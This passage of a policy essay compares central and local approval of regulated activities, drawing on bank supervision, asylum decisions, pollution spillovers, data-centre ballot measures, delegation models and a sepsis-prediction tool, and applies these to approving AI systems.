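In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, broadly those with more than €30 billion in assets, and left smaller ones to national supervisors. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) followed 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to the ECB and 14 stayed under national supervision.

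All 43 banks used their own statistical models to estimate how risky each borrower was. The estimate helps determine the loan's risk weight. A higher weight requires the bank to hold more capital against the loan, so banks prefer low weights. Supervisors approve the models and can demand more cautious ones. The researchers looked at companies that borrowed from both groups. Two banks lending to the same company may offer different terms, but they should broadly agree on how risky the company is.

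Before the transfer, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the small banks did for the same company, even though their losses on those loans were 0.6 points higher. After the transfer, the large banks' weights rose by about 7 points relative to the small banks' weights, and the difference disappeared. Loan losses showed no matching change, so riskier lending does not explain the rise.

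Large and small banks might have diverged around 2014 for some other reason. But dividing the smaller banks at €15 billion, where no change of supervisor had occurred, showed no similar shift. Among large banks of similar size and complexity, weights rose more at those whose supervisory teams had a lower share of German staff, which also suggests that the supervisors made the difference.

The bias that the ECB removed differed from the American one. German supervisors had favoured large banks but had not treated troubled banks more gently than healthy ones. The authors interpret this as a sign of the supervisors' closeness to powerful institutions rather than concern for the local economy.

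The gain in equal treatment seems to have come at the expense of some information. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by their chance of default, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that kept their local supervisor and fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, at the larger banks under the ECB. The larger banks' models were still better, but their lead had narrowed. Their estimates of default risk also moved closer together. If the borrowers differ in risk, increasingly similar estimates mean that unlike cases are being treated alike.

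The transfer also left the large banks under stricter supervision than the small banks. The large banks cut their lending to a given company by about 10% relative to the small banks, and riskier loans and bonds shifted towards the small banks. The EU similarly divides AI supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. If the AI Office proves stricter, model developers may leave the riskier applications to independent companies.

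### One national body, many reviewers

Asylum in the United States is centralised. Federal officials decide cases under federal law, and the states have no role in the decisions. Those decisions should be consistent if having one national decision-maker is enough.

US asylum decisions are very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions at four levels of the asylum system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. A Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

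Perhaps the strict judges just had weaker cases. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* sets out why random assignment rules this out. As in a drug trial, chance gives every judge an equivalent mix of applicants once each has heard enough of them, so any large difference that remains within a court must come from something other than the merits. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that grant rates varied with the judge's gender and previous career. (They also varied with the quality of the applicant's lawyer, which is a different kind of luck.)

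Offices of the same agency can differ too. *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*, an analysis of government records by the advocacy group Human Rights First, reports that between the 2017 and 2020 fiscal years the New York asylum office granted asylum at one-sixth the rate of the San Francisco office. The discrepancy was twice as large as in 2010–2014. The two cities may attract different applicants, so this is weaker evidence than the Miami courtroom comparison. Still, it suggests that much of the local variation that centralisation was meant to remove can persist within a national agency, and can even grow.

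### Getting reviewers to agree

Written criteria reduce disagreement about what a rule means. If a tool must be "safe for the patients it will rank," each reviewer has to decide how many mistakes are too many. A maximum rate of missed emergencies, stated separately for adults and children, leaves much less to decide. But a precise criterion can measure the wrong thing. Under a rule that the test data must include 500 children, an approver would treat two tools alike even if one ranked those children badly.

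The agency can check whether the criteria are working by giving all its reviewers the same test files, which they score without seeing one another's answers. It can then estimate how much scores vary within and between offices, and retrain reviewers whose scores are far from the rest. AI approval has an advantage over banking here, because reviewers can also run the same set of patient records through every triage tool. They would need to keep some of the records secret and replace them regularly, or companies would tune their tools to the test.

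Adding a second reader can reduce the variance in scores more than merging the authorities. If authorities A and B stay separate and each file gets the average of one score from each, the four possible pairs of reviewers give 46, 50, 50 and 54. The variance is 8, half the 16 that remained after the merger. Two authorities are a favourable case because their opposite leanings cancel out. With many authorities, and a second reader chosen at random from another one, the variance would be 12.5, which is still below 16. This works only if the second reader scores the file before seeing the first score, and it doubles the reviewing time.

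Published precedents help keep decisions consistent over time. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that American law relies heavily on precedent, sentencing guidelines and standard jury instructions to ensure that similar cases are decided alike. An approver could likewise publish every decision with its reasons, including refusals, so that the next applicant can ask why a similar tool passed. China publishes only successful filings, so applicants cannot compare them with refusals. However, following precedent may also repeat a bad early decision in later cases.

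For asylum, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and a stronger, more independent appeal system. They did not recommend quotas, which would make judges' grant rates more similar without ensuring that the right applicants received asylum. Their proposed reforms may be hard to carry out. In a published response, Taylor compared asylum with disability claims, another area of mass decision-making, and described the "unhappy history of attempted reform" in disability claims.

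None of these tools requires a single national approver. Separate state authorities could adopt the same criteria, exchange test files and read one another's cases.

### Which differences to remove

Some differences between places justify different decisions. Staffing, for example, might justify a yes for the teaching hospital and a no for the night clinic. One way to test whether staffing explains the two decisions is to have the approver who said yes to the hospital review the clinic's file, including its staffing. If that approver also refuses the clinic, the two decisions were consistent, but if the approver says yes, the clinic's refusal depended on who reviewed its file.

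The swap only works if the file contains the local facts. An approver who refuses the clinic because of the night shift, but writes only "unsuitable", will look arbitrary to anyone checking from the capital. A central body trying to eliminate inconsistency may then overrule a sensible decision. If approvers had to record the local fact behind each departure from the usual outcome, reviewers could tell which differences were justified and leave those in place.

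Some cases are hard to classify even with a complete file. State examiners were more lenient with banks when local unemployment was high. They may have known which borrowers would recover, which is relevant to a bank's safety, or they may have wanted to protect jobs, which is not relevant because the rating is supposed to measure the bank's condition. A legislature could decide that supervisors should also weigh jobs, but then federal examiners would have to weigh them too.

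## When the costs or benefits fall outside the locality

A state examiner who goes easy on a weak bank protects jobs in the state. If the bank fails anyway, the national deposit insurance fund repays its insured depositors, and banks across the country pay for that fund. Costs or benefits that fall outside the approver's territory are called spillovers, and they are one of the main arguments for moving a decision to a higher level.

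### The spillover test

Let L be a project's net benefit (benefits minus costs) inside the locality, and let E be its net benefit everywhere else, so the total is L + E. An approver that counts only local effects allows the project whenever L is positive. It therefore makes the wrong decision only when L and L + E have opposite signs.

Suppose a factory would bring a town benefits of 10 and cause harm of 15, with 60% of the harm falling on other towns downwind. The town council counts only the harm of 6 that falls on its own town, so it expects a gain of 4 and approves the factory, even though the towns together lose 5.

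A council can also refuse a worthwhile project. Suppose a power line would cost the town 8 in spoiled land and earn it 3 in rent, while people elsewhere would gain 20 from cheaper electricity. The council refuses because the town would lose 5, even though the town and everyone else together would gain 15.

A spillover doesn't always lead to a mistake. If less than a third of the factory's harm left the town, the council would count more than 10 of harm and rightly refuse. It would also be right to refuse the power line if outsiders gained less than 5. Supporters of centralisation therefore need to show that the effects on outsiders are large enough that counting them would reverse the local decision.

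Payment can sometimes correct a local decision without moving it to the central government. The people who gain 20 from the power line could give the town 6, and both sides would be better off. Central governments do something similar with matching grants, which top up local spending on things that also benefit the neighbours. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that the matching rate should rise with the size of the spillover. They also describe models in which voluntary payments between communities make central intervention unnecessary, but suspect that these are exceptions. In practice, neighbours have to agree on who gains and by how much, and any of them can hold out for more.

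### Oates's theorem

In 1972 the American economist Wallace Oates set out his decentralisation theorem. It assumes that a policy in one place doesn't affect other places and that a central government couldn't carry it out more cheaply. Under those assumptions, letting each place choose its own level of the policy is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them.

Suppose two towns differ on how strict an approver should be. On a scale from 0 to 10, one town's ideal is 2 and the other's is 6, and each town's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. The best uniform level is 4, which is 2 away from each ideal, so the total loss is 4 + 4 = 8. Local choice gives each town its ideal and causes no such loss. Centralising is therefore better only if it prevents spillover losses of more than 8.

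Now suppose that strictness in each town also protects the other, so that the best levels for the two towns together are 3 and 7. Left alone, the towns still choose 2 and 6. Each is off by 1, for a total loss of 2, so local choice is still better than a uniform level of 5, which has a loss of 8. With a larger spillover, the best levels might be 5 and 9. Local choice would then have a loss of 9 + 9 = 18, compared with only 8 for a uniform level of 7.

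How much the towns disagree matters as much as the spillover. If their ideals were 3 and 5, half as far apart, the loss from uniformity would be only 2.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a more formal two-community model with the same pattern, in which local control is better when spillovers are weak and central control is better when they are strong. But *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) identifies an exception. If localities already provide more of a public good than the centre would, a larger spillover can strengthen the case for local control, because neighbours also benefit from the extra provision.

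A central approver doesn't have to set the same level everywhere. If it could set 5 in one town and 9 in the other, it would lose nothing compared with local approval, and would do better whenever there was any spillover. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, accepted that such tailoring was conceivable but thought it unlikely, because a central agency has trouble finding out what each place wants and voters press governments to treat every place equally.

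The pressure for equal treatment is probably weaker for approvals than for public services, because planning ministers normally approve some sites and refuse others. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to central rules and to decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

Members of a national legislature represent particular places, and a bare majority of them can keep the benefits for their own districts and send the costs to the rest. A central approver under pressure from such a majority would still ignore spillovers, but on behalf of a larger group than a single locality.

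### Rivers in Brazil

Some of the best evidence on spillovers comes from Brazil, where county borders changed while the rivers stayed in place. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as districts broke away to form their own. A Brazilian county can fine polluters, and its zoning decisions affect whether people settle on riverbanks without sewers. Sewage released just upstream of a county's border mostly harms people in the next county. When a county splits, a stretch of river that used to be in the middle of it may end up just upstream of a new border.

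Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, analysed 5,989 water quality readings from 372 upstream-downstream pairs of monitoring stations. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down organic waste such as sewage. They compared each stretch of river before and after the borders changed, which ruled out permanent differences between rivers as an explanation.

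Pollution rose by about 3% for each extra border between two stations. It also rose by 1.5–3% for each kilometre closer a river got to the border where it left the county. A typical county split added one border and halved a station's distance to the exit border, from 6 km to 3 km, which together raised pollution by about 9%.

Counties don't split at random, and a fast-growing district might both break away and produce more sewage. Lipscomb and Mobarak checked for this by repeating their analysis as if the counties had split years earlier, and found no significant effect from these false splits. The check is more convincing for distance to the border than for the number of borders. For the number of borders, the false splits still came with an increase of about 2%, though this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Pollution from soil erosion also supports their result, because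 officials can't easily steer erosion towards one end of a county, and it showed no consistent pattern at borders.

The spillover persisted even though Brazilian federal law set minimum environmental standards, which counties could tighten. Negotiation may have worked better. Where river basin committees brought upstream and downstream governments together, pollution rose by 0.3% for each kilometre closer to the point where the river left the county, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. However, only 339 of the readings came from these areas, and Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result merely suggestive.

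A similar effect occurs on a larger scale in American rivers. The Clean Water Act lets states take over enforcement from the federal government. Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005) estimates that free riding by the states that did so worsened water quality by 4%.

*Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026) attributes the boom in county splitting partly to generous federal subsidies, which meant that taxpayers elsewhere covered some of the cost of each new local government. New splits practically stopped after Congress amended the constitution in 1996 to centralise approval of new municipalities and require evidence that they could support themselves.

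### Do places compete by lowering their standards?

A town may relax its standards to attract a factory, and the next town may then relax its own to avoid losing one. Both can end up with lower standards than either wanted. The risk of this "race to the bottom" is a common argument for central control, but the evidence that such races happen is mixed.

In 2002, Oates was sceptical that states would race to the bottom. The Reagan administration had handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, and the handful of studies of that period found no fall in spending on pollution control and no decline in environmental quality. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examined how states enforced federal pollution law between 1985 and 2000. States did respond to their economic competitors, but not in the one-sided way a race to the bottom implies,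 where states follow competitors that weaken enforcement but not those that strengthen it.

Newer work is more worrying. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods) did find the one-sided pattern in 35 years of state enforcement of mining and air pollution rules. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) found that economic competition between states had driven the spread of state laws that forbid a state's own environmental agencies from being stricter than federal law requires.

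Strict rules in one place can also lead others to tighten theirs. California set tougher limits on car emissions than the rest of the US, other states copied them, and carmakers had a reason to build more of their cars to the Californian standard. This "California effect" doesn't seem to extend to regulation in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what companies in each state spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. They found that California had at best a minor influence on other states, and even its immediate neighbours did not appear to follow it.

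A likely reason for the difference is that a manufacturer can move its factory out of a strict state and still sell there, but a carmaker can escape California's rules only by giving up its Californian customers.

State rules for frontier AI models, like those for cars, can reach companies based elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so moving to Texas would not exempt a developer. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three laws.

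This influence is also a spillover. The three states have roughly 20% of the US population but, by lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of the national AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Their legislators are setting terms for people in other states, to whom they don't answer. None of the three laws requires approval before release, but a state licence written in the same way would affect other states just as much.

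### Gas pipelines and power lines

A company that wants to build a gas pipeline across several US states applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. If the commission approves the route, the company can compel landowners along it to sell the rights it needs. A company that wants to build a power line across the same states generally needs approval from each state.

Power lines therefore face the same problem as the project that the council refused despite its total gain of 15. Northern Pass was a plan to carry Canadian hydroelectricity through New Hampshire, mainly for customers in Massachusetts. New Hampshire's siting committee unanimously rejected it in 2018 because the developers had not shown that the line was compatible with the orderly development of the region. Massachusetts turned to a route through Maine, where 59% of voters backed a measure to block that line in 2021. The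 developer had already started building, and the Maine courts eventually let construction continue.

In 2005, Congress let the federal commission approve some transmission lines in designated corridors if a state withheld approval. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that this power did not cover lines a state had rejected. Congress extended it to those lines in 2021.

Federal approval of pipelines avoids a state-by-state veto, but it may undercount local harm. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has rejected very few pipelines since the late 1990s. Developers may be withdrawing weak applications, or national regulators may give little weight to damage to a farmer's field. States still have some control through water law. New York refused a water quality certificate for the Constitution pipeline in 2016, and the company abandoned the project four years later even though it had federal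 approval.

The contrast between pipelines and power lines is only suggestive. Power lines might face more opposition under any approval system, because transmission towers are visible for miles while pipelines run underground.

### Nuclear waste

A nuclear waste repository benefits everyone who has used nuclear electricity, but the risk falls on the locality that hosts it. The spillover test predicts that localities will refuse to host one and that a central government will have to overrule them.

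The US government overruled Nevada's objection to a nuclear waste site. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which ended work on candidate sites in Texas, the home state of the Speaker of the House, and Washington state, the home of the majority leader. Nevada had two representatives and no nuclear power stations. Its governor vetoed the project in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode the veto. Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Washington, D.C., and the Obama administration dropped it in 2010. By then the government had spent about $15 billion, and the site had received no waste.

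Finland and Sweden gave municipalities the right to refuse a nuclear waste repository. The council of Eurajoki, on Finland's west coast, voted 20 to 7 for one in 2000, and the Finnish parliament ratified the plan the next year. In Sweden, voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further investigation of their areas in the 1990s. The waste company went elsewhere, and the council of Östhammar accepted the repository in 2020.

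These cases are consistent with the test, because the local balance of costs and benefits was different. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so some of the waste was produced locally and many residents worked in the industry. The Swedish industry also agreed to fund local development in both Östhammar and the rival finalist, Oskarshamn, with the larger share going to the municipality that wasn't chosen. The right to refuse probably helped, since it gave the company a reason to look for a place where the local benefits outweighed the costs. Nevada's experience suggests that the legal power to override a locality may not be enough when a project takes decades and its opponents can outlast several governments.

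### The November 2026 votes on data centres

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers counted as many as 47 measures. The most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Many of the measures were not outright bans, and some limits last only 180 days.

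A data centre brings its host town tax revenue, some jobs, noise and pressure on its water supply. Outside the town, people across the region may pay more for electricity, and people everywhere can use the AI. Towns are likely to approve too many data centres if higher bills are the main outside effect, and too few if the main one is the benefit to users.

Electricity costs were a major concern in Ohio, where WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that every community with a measure on the ballot voted for limits. Trenton banned data centres over 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote. But WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes the rise in energy costs as statewide. If a developer builds a data centre in the next town on the same grid, Trenton's residents will avoid the noise, but they may pay about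 as much for power as if it had been built in Trenton, and the other town will collect the taxes.

A town that cared only about money might therefore do better to accept the data centre and let the whole state share the higher electricity bills. Voters in Ohio did the opposite, perhaps because they cared more about noise, water and secrecy than about taxes, or because they hoped that enough local refusals would add up to a statewide one. Organisers are now collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban large data centres throughout Ohio. A statewide decision would better match how widely the electricity costs are spread, but a ban would also bind any town that wanted a data centre.

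In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 residents, roughly three-quarters of voters rejected a measure aimed at slowing industrial projects such as data centres. Thornton and Ford (2026) report in *US midterms* that a large data centre was already under construction there. A councillor warned that the developer might respond to the measure by having its land removed from the town, which would put the tax revenue at risk. The data centre could then have operated next to Harwood without paying the town anything.

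The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, but if a project moves from Ohio to Indiana, only Ohio loses the investment. AI users lose only the difference between the rejected site and the next best one. That difference may be small so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026), more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. Users will lose more if the good alternative sites run out. English ministers have overridden local refusals, so they evidently consider the national benefit large.

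When a developer moves a project to another locality, the harm moves too. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and quotes an organiser who says companies choose marginalised and predominantly Black areas. If towns with money and lawyers refuse first, the facilities may go to places less able to resist, and no local approver has to consider the harm there.

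### A frontier model and a city's cameras

The release of a frontier model can affect people almost anywhere. Suppose a release would do 1,000 units of harm worldwide and bring 900 units of benefit, of which 100 are profits, wages and taxes in the developer's home country. That country has 4% of the world's population, about the US share, and the harm and remaining benefits are spread evenly across the world's people. A national approver that counted only effects on its own people would add the 100 to 4% of the remaining benefits (32) and subtract 4% of the harm (40). It would find a net gain of 92 and approve the release, even though the world as a whole would be 100 units worse off.

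This mistake comes from hosting the developer, not from wide effects alone, so the bias is strongest where the company is based. Without the benefit of 100 at home, the same country would count benefits of 32 against harm of 40 and correctly refuse.

Moving the decision from California to Washington would do little to correct the neglect of outside harm when that harm is worldwide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deployment gives California a benefit of 100 and causes a harm of 200, spread evenly across the world's population. California has about 0.5% of that population and the US about 4%. A Californian approver would therefore count a harm of 1 and find a net gain of 99, while a national approver would count a harm of 8 and find a net gain of 92. Both would ignore at least 96% of the harm. A harm concentrated in the US would strengthen the case for a national approver, but for worldwide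 harms, the spillover argument against letting a state decide also applies to a nation.

By contrast, the effects of a camera system in one city fall mostly on its residents. Suppose the police want software that matches faces on the street against a list of wanted people. Residents would gain from any extra arrests, and they would bear most of the wrongful stops and the loss of privacy. If the city council puts the benefit to residents at 6 and the harm at 9, refusing the system would be a mistake only if outsiders had a net gain of more than 3. Commuters and neighbouring towns might gain or lose something, but probably not that much.

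The answer changes if the city lets other police forces search its footage. A visitor could then face arrest hundreds of miles away because of a system their own representatives never approved. The city could still decide whether to put up the cameras, while a state or national body decided who else may search the footage.

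## What local approvers know that a central body does not

Spillovers are a reason to move a decision to a central body, but a common reason to keep it local is that people nearby know things that people further away don't. A city council may know that one of the police's proposed cameras would overlook the door of a drug clinic, while a national office would see only the camera's location on a map.

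Hayek made the classic version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might be the best judge of scientific questions, but thought people underrated "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. He argued that society benefits from such knowledge only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it, or actively cooperate in them.

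Hayek also explained why local approvers can't simply report what they know. A central authority has to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter. Suppose two rural clinics both report one nurse on duty at night. A doctor lives next door to one clinic and comes when called, but the nearest doctor to the other is an hour away. The regulator could add a question about doctors to its form, but at the next clinic the important fact might be that the internet connection fails in storms. The answer about the doctor would also go out of date if the doctor moved.

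The argument supports local approval only indirectly, because Hayek was defending markets against central planning. In a market the shipper acts on his own knowledge, while a city council or provincial regulator is an authority that has to learn about the clinic from someone else. Hayek also said that the "man on the spot" needs information about the wider economy, which he gets from prices. People who use tin don't have to know why it is scarce, only that it now costs more. A town that refuses a power line has no similar price to show how much the refusal harms everyone else.

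### Formal and real authority

A central approver could keep the decision and ask local officials for a recommendation. Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyse this arrangement in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, with a supranational authority and a country as one example. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a case will usually accept the subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. If China's national internet regulator were too busy to test a model properly and accepted the province's assessment, the province would in effect have made the decision. Urgency has the same effect, because the superior has no time to investigate.

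Formal authority still matters because local officials have less reason to investigate a case if the centre may overrule them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre's preferred decision is worth 1 to the centre, the local office's preferred decision is worth 0.7 to the centre on average, and nothing happens if neither understands the case. The centre understands 20% of cases on its own. The local office understands 50% if the centre can overrule it, and 80% if it has the final say.

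- If the centre keeps the decision, it can expect 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.48.
- If the local office decides, and takes the centre's advice when it has no view of its own, the centre can expect (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.60.

The whole gain from delegating comes from the local office's extra effort. If the office still worked out only half its cases, delegating would give the centre 0.45, slightly less than keeping the decision. A centre that could work out 60% of cases itself should also keep the decision, since it would get 0.74 by keeping it and 0.68 by delegating. This fits Aghion and Tirole's conclusion that superiors should keep the decisions they already understand well.

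Local officials may also hold back what they know if their aims differ enough from the centre's, because a better-informed centre is more likely to overrule them. Officials who have the final say can share information without that risk.

### Delegate or ask for advice?

Officials who do report may slant their reports. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares a centre that asks a better-informed agent for advice with one that lets the agent decide. It finds that the centre should delegate unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the centre's uncertainty.

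The standard model, set out in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), makes this precise. Suppose a regulator is setting conditions for the triage tool at one hospital. On a scale of leniency, 0 stands for the strictest conditions that any hospital should have and 1 for the most lenient. The right value for this hospital, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The local approver knows t, but the centre doesn't and can't check what the local approver reports. The centre's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and t. The local approver wants the decision to be t + b, where b is its bias. The approver may be lenient because the hospital is a large employer, or because it has grown close to the industry.

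If the local approver decides, it chooses t + b, and the centre always loses b². With a bias of 0.1, that is 0.01.

If the centre decides on the local approver's advice, it can't rely on exact reports, because an approver who expected to be believed would report t + 0.1 instead of t. If the centre subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the approver would add more. Only a vague report is credible. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative credible report is "low" if t is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The centre responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An approver whose hospital is exactly at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Approvers below 0.3 therefore prefer the response to "low" and those above it prefer the response to "high", so none of them gains by lying.

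The centre's decision is now right on average but often wrong for the particular hospital. Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gives the expected loss as

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

where n is the number of ranges that the local approver can credibly tell apart. This is the largest whole number for which 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, n is 2 and the loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating.

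With a bias of 0.4, even the two-range report is uninformative, because the local approver would say "high" whatever the truth. The centre does best to ignore it and choose 0.5 every time, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.16 if it delegated. The two options have the same expected loss at a bias of about 0.289, the standard deviation of t, which measures the centre's uncertainty.

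A centre that learns more for itself should therefore delegate less. With a bias of 0.2, the centre loses 0.04 if it delegates and about 0.061 if it asks for advice. But if it first learned from an inspection which half of the scale the hospital was in, it could choose the middle of that half and lose about 0.021 without advice.

The model also makes spillovers and local knowledge comparable. A town that ignores the harm it does to its neighbours is biased from the centre's point of view, and the choice between local and central approval depends on whether that bias is larger than the centre's ignorance of local conditions.

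### Where the result changes

The model assumes that the decision can take any value, which is roughly true when an approver sets conditions, but many approvals are closer to a plain yes or no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that for a yes-or-no decision, an uninformed centre does equally well by delegating or asking for advice as long as the local approver's bias is small. The centre knows that the approver is a little too keen, but it follows every recommendation because the recommended projects are still worth accepting on average. If the bias is large and the centre would refuse without good evidence, it does better to keep the decision and refuse. Asking for advice is also better than delegating when the centre has some information of its own, because it can combine that information with the advice. The case for giving a local body the final say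 is therefore weaker for a bare permit than for a permit with detailed conditions.

Local officials may also choose what to find out. In Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2018), an expert who has the final say learns only which decision he himself would prefer. An expert who has to persuade someone else may study what that person cares about, so that his advice carries weight. Asking for advice can then work better than delegating, but only if the decision-maker can see what the expert studied. A central approver could get some of this benefit by telling local officials which tests to run and asking for the records.

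Dessein finds that a centre that lets local officials decide but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one that delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because officials who fear a veto propose what the centre will accept, which hides some of what they know. Garfagnini and colleagues mention a later model in which a veto helps even when the agents' bias is small, because it discourages them from proposing poor projects. English and Welsh ministers' powers to take over planning cases could have either effect.

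All these models describe a single decision, but a local approver that deals with the same regulator every month has a reputation to protect, which should make its reports more honest.

### When local decisions have to fit together

Suppose two neighbouring states each approve triage tools, and ambulances often cross the border. Each state wants conditions that suit its own hospitals, but patients are safer if "urgent" means the same thing on both sides. *When does coordination require centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that this kind of coordination might not require a single approver.

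In the model, a company has two divisions, whose managers know their own markets and care too much about their own profits. The managers can report to a neutral headquarters that makes both decisions, or talk to each other and each decide for themselves. They always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions and imposes a compromise. Each manager responds by exaggerating, which makes the reports less reliable. Managers who decide for themselves become more willing to listen to each other, because a mismatch between their decisions would hurt them both.

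Alonso and colleagues conclude that local decisions can be better even when coordination is extremely important, provided that the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned. Brazil's river committees, where upstream and downstream governments meet, may be an example, since pollution rose less towards the border in the areas they cover. The result is harder to apply to fifty states, because two managers can talk far more easily than fifty. The model also assumes that headquarters has no local bias, which favours the centre.

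### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Medical AI provides the best evidence of how much local facts matter. In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic, rather than a regulator, ran the tests behind the model, but any single body that tests a tool for everyone has the same difficulty accounting for local facts.

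In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also performed worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, with large differences between studies.

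Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

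| Health system | Accuracy (0.5 = guessing) | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If a national approver had set the threshold at 37, the model would have missed more cases in Michigan. At a threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases at Emory but raised many more false alarms. Some of this variation may come from the tuning, because each hospital system was running a slightly different model. That makes central approval even harder, since the regulator would have tested a version that no hospital uses.

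The study also shows that the central developer's second version was more accurate than the first in all four systems, an improvement that better local knowledge alone could not have produced.

Local institutions do not always use their advantage. Wong and colleagues note that health systems often install such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, years after the Michigan results. *From scanner to scalpel*, a 2026 article on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between authorising a product and being ready to use it, with each organisation making its own decisions about testing.

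Small hospitals may have too few cases to test a tool properly. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 emergency patients a year, 20 of whom have sepsis. If the model catches 12 of them, the clinic's estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. MetroHealth had 1,850 sepsis cases and could estimate its rate to within about 2 percentage points. The night clinic knows most about its own staffing, but it would need help from a larger body to find out whether the tool works on its patients.

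### A proposal to combine central and local checks

*A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (Panch, Duralde and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving the regulation of most medical AI to local health systems. A national regulator would review only the riskiest uses, meaning those that run without a clinician checking the result, could seriously harm patients, or are designed for nationwide use, such as in a screening programme.

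They give four reasons. AI tools are easier to develop than drugs, so a central regulator will have too many to review. The tools need to change as the data change, which adds to the workload. Their failures are hard to predict because developers often can't explain how the tools reach their results. And a regulator that examines a tool in isolation can't see the staff, habits and equipment that determine how well it works.

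Panch and colleagues also accept that their proposal isn't feasible yet. It would need

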